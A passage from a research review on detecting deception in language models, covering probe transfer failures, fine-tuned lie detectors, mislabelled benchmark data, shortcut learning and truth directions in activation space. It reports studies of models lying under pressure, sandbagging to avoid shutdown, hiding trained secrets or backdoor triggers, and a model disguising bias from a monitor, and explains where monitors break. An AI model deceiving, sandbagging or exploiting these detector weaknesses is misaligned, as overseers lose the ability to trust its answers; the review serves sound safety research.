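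Using a larger model does not solve the problem by itself. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the text's style changed. Training on varied styles raised their AUROCs back to about 0.98, even on unseen styles, so that weakness came from a narrow training set. Kumar attributes the failures between domains to the geometry of the activations and rules out a poor choice of layer. The best single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80.

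### Different subjects and different kinds of lie

*Rift* (2026) tested whether probes transfer between subjects when the kind of lie stays the same. It collected honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on one subject transferred perfectly to the other two at intermediate layers. But every false answer followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probes may have learned to detect the invitation, in which case changing the subject hardly tested whether they could detect lying.

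Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) varies the kind of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. Each model wrote its own responses, so the activations come from the model that lied. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure.

| Dataset | How the model lies |
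|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A system prompt tells it to mislead the user about whether a statement is true |
| Convincing game | It claims the opposite of its established description of itself |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise gets right |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Insider trading | It hides its use of an inside tip |
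| Gender-Secret | After fine-tuning, it knows the user's gender and denies knowing it |
| Soft-Trigger | After fine-tuning, it answers falsely when a trigger appears |

The benchmark includes a probe trained on paired instructions, much like Apollo's. With a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests, it is near chance on most of the datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, measured transfer more fully in the 70B Llama model. They trained probes on each of the first five datasets in the table and on the paired instructions, then tested every probe on all six sets. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below 0.5. The 0.732 average is well above the small models' 0.468, which came from different data, but well below Apollo's 0.96.

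One especially strong reversal in the 70B model occurred at layer 20, where a probe trained on paired instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 on false denials of knowledge. A probe trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model, had an AUROC of 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies because they all scored below the threshold set from ordinary requests.

More training data of the same kind does not help detectors transfer to other kinds of lying. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks on instructed deception in all four models. The networks had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on three others. On harm-pressure choice they were no better than chance, scoring 0.49 in Llama and 0.47 in Mistral. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, scores on instructed deception kept rising while transfer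 fell slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the networks partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The networks never received the text of that instruction, but the activations can still reflect it. In Llama, the networks transferred best to the convincing game, whose system prompts can also tell the model to lie.

The same pattern appeared in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026. Afterwards EleutherAI, an open research group that took part, ran five of its linear probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but significantly reversed the ranking of honest and deceptive examples on at least one other outside its training data. EleutherAI's final entry used a single probe, and only on transcripts that contained tool calls but no factual claims to check.

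### Lies that come from training

In most of these datasets, the model lies because of a prompt. A model that had learned to lie during training would be more worrying, and Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between prompted and learned lies. Their prompted lies were false answers to trivia questions, under 64 system prompts that gave the model a reason to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. This is some evidence that the 70B model's size helped in Apollo's tests.

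The researchers then trained versions of Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters, to behave in certain ways and deny it. One version fabricates citations in answers about AI safety, and another tailors its answers to the user's assumed gender. These models reason openly about their secret before they answer, so the researchers could check that the model had it in mind. On the trained liars, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of Apollo-style probes fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

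The probes may have failed because training changed how the model represents a lie, or because denying a secret is a different kind of lie from giving a false trivia answer. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt of a model that had not been trained to lie. Apollo-style probes still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail. A second type of probe uses the activation where the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt, but its median was 0.65 on the models trained to lie, so training is the more likely cause of that probe's drop in accuracy.

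### Fine-tuning a model to report lies

Perhaps a probe is too weak a learner. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did not use probes. They fine-tuned the language models themselves to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Such a detector can use everything the model computes, at every layer.

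To collect lies, the researchers compared models' answers with and without pressure in 12 settings, as in the MASK benchmark. In one, a model that represents a celebrity family denies that a member went to prison. In another, a chess model is told that it will be shut down if its rating exceeds a limit, and it picks a bad move. In a third, the model sees examples in which the starred answer is always right, then a question with a star beside a wrong answer. It picks the starred answer and defends it with reasons that never mention the star. Other settings test sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

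Gemma-3 detectors were trained on half of the types of lie, with about 5,000 examples per training run, and tested on the other half. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved with a prompt and no training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither longer training nor combining datasets closed the gap.

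Detectors transferred better between settings that looked similar. Training on one kind of sycophancy helped detect other kinds. Training on cases where the model falsely denied that it could draw ASCII art helped in the chess setting, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on other types of lie were almost useless for detecting this kind of pretense, called sandbagging.

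Large models often did better without training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the transcripts, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma-3-27B. Every model was better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than whether it had itself lied. Fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-235B were inconclusive because its scores without training left so little room for improvement. The failure to transfer is therefore well established only for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and only for this method of fine-tuning.

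Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The model may not know why it answered as it did. If the star determined the answer but nothing about the star reaches the part of the computation that writes the explanation, then the model is making up a plausible reason and hiding nothing. Training it to report a lie asks for information it doesn't have. In support of this, detectors often missed unfaithful explanations even after training on them.
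- Some of the lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer might change it because of how the user phrased the question, with no aim of misleading anyone.
- The context may change what the model believes. While it plays a company's spokesperson, it may hold the spokesperson's view of a product recall.

In each case, a detector can do well within one setting by learning features of that setting, such as agreement with the user or a claim of inability. The researchers did not test the explanations by looking inside the models. The first explanation applies mainly to detectors that rely on self-report, because a probe could in principle find traces of the star in the activations even if the model could never mention it.

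### Whether the lies are one behaviour

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the second and third explanations in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they doubt that most existing test sets contain it. They compare it with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect's shape misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will conclude. A poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to change what the opponent believes.

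Telling strategic deception from habit requires changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical is probably acting out of habit. Few datasets include such a test for models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned, through rewards, to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of criticising certain nationalities. A detector of strategic deception should flag only the first case.

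Role play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model was probably not trying to deceive anyone. By contrast, when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had changed the model's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest answer. The convincing game in Liars' Bench, which inspired this experiment, may have the same problem.

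The criticism also applies to Apollo's insider-trading test, which gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. If lying to Alpha's boss is role play, then the test is not very different from the training data of a probe that learned from role-playing scenarios. Doubts about labels therefore affect the successes as well as the failures.

Other researchers criticize the definition of lying in Liars' Bench, which doesn't require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI points to a response in the benchmark where the model states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places the city in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the benchmark's definition, although it could hardly fool anyone. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter rule about belief, under which the model must know that its statement is false in the same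 conversation where it makes it. A correct answer in another conversation isn't enough.

These differences in the labelling rule produce concept shift, since a performed lie can count as deception in one dataset and as harmless in another. Sycophancy, role play, sandbagging and unfaithful explanations also differ in what a model would have to know or want for each to be a lie, so they may have little in common internally. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to depend on separate mechanisms, but leave open whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic ones. Some evidence suggests that the signals are separate. Natarajan and colleagues gained 0.032 AUROC over their baseline with the best single set of training instructions, and up to 0.108 when they used the test results to pick the best set for each type of deception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum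 Hypothesis*, probes that transferred well between other types of truth failed on sycophantic lies, yet a probe trained on all the types together did well on each. As with the error probes, the success of the jointly trained probe counts against the labels being contradictory.

### How much the labels explain

Wrong labels are common in these datasets. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their first labels with full information about each case, and about 25% changed. For "self-sycophancy", where models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own, 46% changed. Some of the first labels were wrong because a model asked the same question twice sometimes changes its answer at random, and any random change towards the user's opinion was counted as a lie. Cooney and colleagues checked the harm-pressure choice set for Llama with a model that does not refuse hazardous questions.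 Its results contradicted 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

Simple arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Let $a$ be the share of "lie" labels that are wrong, $b$ the share of "honest" labels that are wrong, and $A$ the AUROC the detector would have with correct labels. If the mislabelled cases otherwise look like ordinary members of their true class, the measured AUROC is

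$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every disputed label in the harm-pressure set were wrong ($a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.13$), a perfect detector would score about 0.77. The networks that Goyal and colleagues trained scored 0.49 on this set, which would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.48. So they failed there even if all the disputed labels are wrong. Errors of this kind pull a score towards 0.5 and can't push it below 0.5 unless more than half of the labels are wrong, so they can't explain reversed rankings either.

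There is also direct evidence that two of the reversals came from what the probe learned from the activations, because the results changed while the labels stayed the same. In the 70B model, the probe ranked false denials in reverse at layer 20 and correctly at layer 40. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC for sandbagging changed from 0.221 to 0.577 with the choice of tokens.

A detector can learn labelling errors if they are consistent. If a dataset labels every change of mind in the user's favour as a lie, a detector trained on it will learn to spot agreement, score well on other examples from that dataset, and fail wherever lying doesn't involve agreement. Random errors would also have lowered scores on the types of lying the detectors were trained on. If a quarter of the labels in both classes had been wrong at random, no detector could have exceeded 0.75, yet the fine-tuned ones reached 0.95.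 The doubtful labels that remain in the Anthropic study therefore probably follow a consistent pattern, in settings such as sycophancy and role play. Faulty labels are a plausible explanation for the failure to transfer from factual lies to role play.

Unreliable labels are a poor explanation for why detectors trained on other lies did especially badly on sandbagging, because the sandbagging labels seem to be among the most reliable. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 90% of the sandbagging examples they both labelled, compared with 70% for unfaithful explanations, though there were only ten examples of each.

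In the part of Liars' Bench that tests false denials, some lies and some honest answers consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Al Zami and colleagues found 78 such lies and 112 such honest answers in Llama's data, which a monitor that reads only the reply cannot separate. A probe at the middle layer, trained on paired instructions, separated them with an AUROC of 0.779. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and EleutherAI found that the question alone can reveal a lot about whether a denial is false. It gave three language models 120 conversations in which Gemma-3-27B appears to deny knowing the answer to a trivia question, always in the same words. Without access to Gemma's activations, the three models told false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether one of these models could answer the trivia question predicted the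 label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe that does well on denials may likewise be measuring how widely known the answer is.

Models that lie because of their training pose the hardest labelling problem, since the label depends on a belief that someone tried to instil. Cooney and colleagues tested the Gender-Secret model for male users from Liars' Bench on new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The model assumed the user was a man 49% of the time. It is therefore unclear how firmly it holds the belief, and a detector that classifies its denials as honest may sometimes be right. The gender-secret models that Cooney and colleagues trained themselves assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. To show that a model holds a secret belief, researchers have to detect it, in this case by reading the model's written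 reasoning. The resulting test sets can include only lies that at least one method already exposes.

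## What a detector may learn instead of the misbehaviour

Even with correct labels, a detector can learn something other than the misbehaviour. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to play a game, and no honest answer does, a probe that recognises the instruction separates the two perfectly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for such rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real use.

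### How a probe comes to rely on a shortcut

Suppose that a probe can read two features from the activations. One is a real sign of deception, which appears in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones. The other is a fiction prompt, which appears in 95% of the deceptive training transcripts and 5% of the honest ones. In the target domain, say an app for writing stories, the real sign is as reliable as before, but 95% of the honest transcripts and only 5% of the deceptive ones have a fiction prompt. With 200 transcripts in each class, and no other connection between the two features, the counts are:

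| Fiction prompt | Real sign | Probe's score | Training: deceptive | Training: honest | Target: deceptive | Target: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +5.14 | 171 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| yes | no | +0.75 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 171 |
| no | yes | −0.75 | 9 | 19 | 171 | 1 |
| no | no | −5.14 | 1 | 171 | 19 | 9 |

Fitting minimises the average cross-entropy, whichever features achieve that. A probe that always outputs 50% has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. Using only the real sign lowers it to 0.33, using only the fiction prompt lowers it to 0.20, and using both lowers it to 0.12. The fitted probe therefore uses both features and gives the prompt more weight. Its score for each row is the natural logarithm of the ratio of deceptive to honest training transcripts in that row, for example ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75. Where the features disagree, the prompt determines whether the score is positive or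 negative.

With a threshold of zero, this probe flags 190 of the 200 deceptive training transcripts and 10 of the honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.99. In the target domain, it flags 10 deceptive transcripts and 190 honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.09. Testing it on new transcripts from the training domain would not reveal this failure, because the fiction prompts accompany the lies in those transcripts too.

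A complete reversal is the worst case. If half of the transcripts in each class of the target had a fiction prompt, the AUROC would be 0.70. If the target had no fiction prompts, the AUROC would be 0.90, the same as the real sign alone would give, but a threshold of zero would flag nothing. So when a shortcut disappears, a new threshold may be enough.

In this example, the features disagree in 56 of the 400 training transcripts, which gives the fitting procedure at least some evidence about each of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game where two possible labels always agree in training. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on allies could be detecting either the true bit or the answer the game requires, because the two are identical in those cases. They are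 opposites with a rival, so a probe that detects the required answer will rank the true bits backwards.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, the probe trained only on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. The activations still encoded the true bit, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which weakens the comparison, but too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, not 0.

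The label a probe follows can depend on small details. Jayabahu trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using ally trials under different system prompts. Two of the probes classified new ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

### Tasks and phrasing as shortcuts

RAGTruth is a dataset of model responses that human annotators checked for hallucinations, or statements the supplied source doesn't support. It covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

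A classifier that flags every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as three published detectors that use the model's internal states, which scored between 0.70 and 0.75. A linear probe could also identify the business-description task, which uses JSON input, perfectly from the activations, so this shortcut is available to any internal detector. ReDeEP, one of the three, scored 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.40 on business descriptions, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The overall score can be higher than all of these because many of the pairs that AUROC compares come from different tasks, and a detector can rank those pairs by task alone.

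Within RAGTruth, "JSON prompts are risky" is a true and useful rule, but it doesn't distinguish business descriptions with hallucinations from those without them, and its usefulness depends on the model. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 28% of its business descriptions, so flagging them all would produce mostly false alarms.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Probes trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. These scores are close to chance, but without the shortcut, the single-task probes had little signal to transfer. They scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own tasks, and choosing the best layer for each task raised that to between 0.64 and 0.69.

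Detectors trained on malicious prompts often learn the phrasing as a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other malicious collections.

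To find out what the classifiers responded to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In three models, the classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the classifiers accepted 83–100% as harmless. The test was hard because each altered prompt was nearly a copy of a malicious one from a dataset used in training. But the classifiers also flagged 40–80% of independently written harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. When asked whether a prompt was safe, the models themselves were right at least 96% of the time. So the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the classifiers had learned something other than harmfulness.

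### The author of the text and the tokens that count

A detector can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that read embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text. The detectors caught 89% of the sandbagging in tests that mixed text from several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. They could also distinguish one model's honest text from another's, which shows that they had learned to recognise the model. These detectors don't read the activations of the model that wrote the text, but a probe that does could learn the same shortcut if its training transcripts came from several models.

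The choice of tokens affects which surface features influence a probe's scores. The previous section described a role-play probe in Llama-3.2-3B that ranked sandbagging responses backwards when it averaged the whole response (AUROC 0.221), but not when it averaged the last four tokens (0.577). Format is a likely reason, because the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones are structured multiple-choice answers. Replacing all 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that states only the chosen answer raised the whole-response AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC to 0.385.

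The response format therefore affects the scores from the two averaging rules in opposite ways. It doesn't fully explain the reversal, since the whole-response score was still below 0.5 after the replacement. The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that led to a response being labelled "deceptive", so a lower score may be partly because there was less deception left to detect.

A detector that relies on a shortcut can seem to transfer better than it does if the shortcut also works in the target domain. That may be why the probes in *Rift* transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. Petr Nyoma warns in the paper that they may have learned to tell the fiction-game prompts from the direct questions. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits this explanation because a difference in wording should be easy to detect from the first layers on. *Rift* includes a check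 that uses filler to make the honest prompts as long as the lying ones, but applies it only to a different measure of the activations, not to the probe.

Nyoma also transferred probes to other model families. The probes averaged 0.933 when the lies kept the same format and 0.821 when the format changed too. The drop suggests that the probes relied partly on the format, while the score of 0.821 suggests that they had also learned something else. Neither number measures how well a probe would do on a new format within one model, which Nyoma leaves for later work.

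### What each control rules out

The most direct control is to use matched pairs, in which the positive and negative cases differ only in the behaviour. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applies this control to probes that detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent reads. Earlier studies compared the moment when the agent reads the attack with other moments in the same conversation. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the model, scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on that comparison.

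Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless case to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows the percentage of harmless cases that the probe flagged in applications it had seen in training, as a median across six models.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
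|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| Standard, with twins | 22 | 89 | 50 |
| Standard, with look-alikes | 37 | 12 | 42 |
| Standard, with both | 16 | 9 | 26 |

Clean twins mainly rule out position as a shortcut, and look-alikes mainly rule out formatting. A probe trained with only the twins still flagged 89% of the look-alikes, so a matched pair controls only for what its two members share. Removing shortcuts can expose how weak the remaining signal is. At its default threshold, the full version of the improved probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text in new applications, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

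If the suspected shortcut is a single number, such as response length, researchers can control for it after training by comparing only examples with similar values. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination probe with an AUROC of 0.894 on data where response length alone gives 0.664. Among responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC falls only to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

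Fixed templates give every response the same wording, which rules out differences in length, layout and style. They don't control for the prompt, which still affects the activations of the response. In the sandbagging experiment above, the name of each item's question set is enough to rank the cases with an AUROC of 0.946, and the template doesn't change the questions. For *Rift*, a better control would be a fiction game in which the model has to tell the truth. One of its other experiments comes close by asking the same question in a game where the model must fool an opponent and in one where it helps a teammate.

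Same-model comparisons rule out the author's style as an explanation, but not mistakes. A model that sandbags gives wrong answers, so a detector of wrong answers would seem to detect sandbagging. Lin and colleagues found this problem when a trusted model rated how suspicious another model's output looked, as suspicion had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness. *Rift* controls for mistakes by comparing a model that lies when it sees a trigger with one that learned only the same wrong answers. But the two models were trained differently, so a detector could again succeed by identifying the model. *Same Question, Different Lies* instead looks at how one model answers reworded versions of a question. A model that can't answer should fail in much the same way each time, while one that is pretending may be inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report that this method catches 67% of sandbagging with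 a false positive rate of 5%.

Text-only baselines show how much of a probe's score the words alone could produce. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that counts words and word pairs scores 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a similar classifier comes within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the two scores are close, the probe may still detect more than vocabulary, but its score isn't evidence that it does.

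*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied this control to hallucination detectors. On HaluEval, where the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, a baseline that only compares their wording scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. On HaluBench, where the prompt contains no answers, the probe scored 0.91 and the text baseline 0.77, so some detectors do beat the text baseline. *The Point of No Return* (2026) gives a clearer example for deception. It predicts when a model's reasoning commits to deceiving, and finds that word counts perform near chance while activations carry a useful signal.

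A detector that outperforms a classifier based on word counts must be using more than vocabulary, but it may still rely on subtler features of the text, such as word order or meaning. To rule these out, Hollinsworth and colleagues build cases that a reader can't classify from the transcript alone. They keep only exam questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then add a hint that makes it change its answer. The transcript shows the new answer but not what the model believed before.

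Shuffled labels test whether a probe is just flexible enough to fit anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe on random labels, subtract its accuracy from that of the real one, and call the difference selectivity. A probe that relies entirely on a shortcut will also have high selectivity, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and the shortcut too. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous when they take high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property being probed.

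Shuffling labels more carefully can rule out a particular shortcut. A probe that predicts whether a line of reasoning will recover could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so position alone cannot account for their scores.

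## General and task-specific directions in activation space

A detector may fail in a new domain because the activations contain no signal that works in both domains, in which case every domain needs its own detector. Or such a signal may exist, but the probe didn't learn it from the training examples, perhaps because a shortcut was easier to learn. Better training data or a better way of fitting the probe might then be enough.

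### One direction or many

The most optimistic view is that a model represents the truth of any statement along one direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) is the best-known support for this view. According to Poulis and colleagues, directions fitted to simple true and false statements in that work also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

Probes trained to separate true from false sentences often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal*. They found one direction that separates true from false with or without "not", and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". The two directions agree on sentences without "not", so a probe trained only on those sentences cannot distinguish them.

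How well this account fits depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. The general direction dominated by the middle layers. Bao and colleagues report that the direction fitted to plain sentences is closer to the general one in more capable models. So for short factual statements, a single shared direction is a reasonable description of the middle layers.

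It works much less well for lies. Moustafa and colleagues projected the activations of Mistral-Small-24B onto a plane with one direction for truth and one for negation, then trained a probe on the result. Its AUROC averaged 0.48 over four kinds of lie and two layers, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary logistic probe. Probes fitted separately to each kind of lie, using activations after a follow-up question, averaged 0.93. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that average activations follow similar paths through the layers in explicit and implicit lying, but this doesn't guarantee that one probe can classify individual responses in both.

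The opposite view is that each task has its own direction. The best evidence for this comes from Azizian and colleagues, who found that probes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. They could not reconstruct the direction for a target task from the directions for six other tasks.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that both views are partly right. It holds that some directions in activation space work in every domain, some in a few and some in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of them. If so, a probe could transfer poorly even if a general direction exists, or transfer well even if domain-specific ones also exist.

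### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To test the proposal, the researchers assembled true and false statements of five types and worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict ("This is wrong" or "This is not wrong") on a described action |

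Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the statements except the ethical ones. It made the false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that no single type of wording change would reveal the label.

The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if Llama switched to the user's answer. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, except that the user favours Llama's original answer. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

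In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt asks for statements from a dishonest person. True statements go against that request, so the researchers label them as lies. This is an odd use of "lie", since a user who asks for falsehoods and gets a fact isn't really deceived. But the dataset is a useful stress test, because a probe that tracks literal truth should rank the statements in the opposite order from the labels.

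The ten datasets included three of Apollo's deception tests. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example) and to some of Apollo's tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer also failed in the other direction. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, partly reversing the ranking of true and false statements.

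A single linear probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on only one. One linear rule therefore works for all ten, but training on any one dataset doesn't find it.

### When perpendicular probes agree

Much of the evidence for separate directions is low cosine similarity between probes, but ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading. It weights every dimension of activation space equally, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A probe's weight on a dimension that barely varies has almost no effect on its scores.

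*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a two-dimensional example, let $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (1, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is $1 - 1 = 0$ divided by the lengths, so they are perpendicular. Now suppose that the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The top of the fraction is $100 - 1 = 99$, each square root on the bottom is $\sqrt{101}$, and the weighted cosine is $99/101 \approx 0.98$.

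The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. In the example, one probe computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $x_1 - x_2$. Since $x_1$ typically varies ten times as much as $x_2$, the scores rise and fall together. The variation in Llama's activations is similarly uneven. They have 8,192 dimensions, but the effective number in these datasets is below 200.

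Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most of the ordinary cosines were near zero, even between datasets with excellent transfer. This weakens the argument that perpendicular probes imply separate directions, though it doesn't change the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues reported.

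Three of the same four researchers later worked out why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, take a source probe and let $z$ be the gap between its average scores for the target's two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are bell-shaped, the AUROC is $\Phi(z/\sqrt{2})$, the formula given earlier for perpendicular probes that transfer well. If the classes are also equally common and the target's own probe separates them almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is close to $z/\sqrt{4 + z^2}$. Both curves flatten as $z$ grows, and they do so at such similar rates that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

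| $z$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | (AUROC − 0.5) ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

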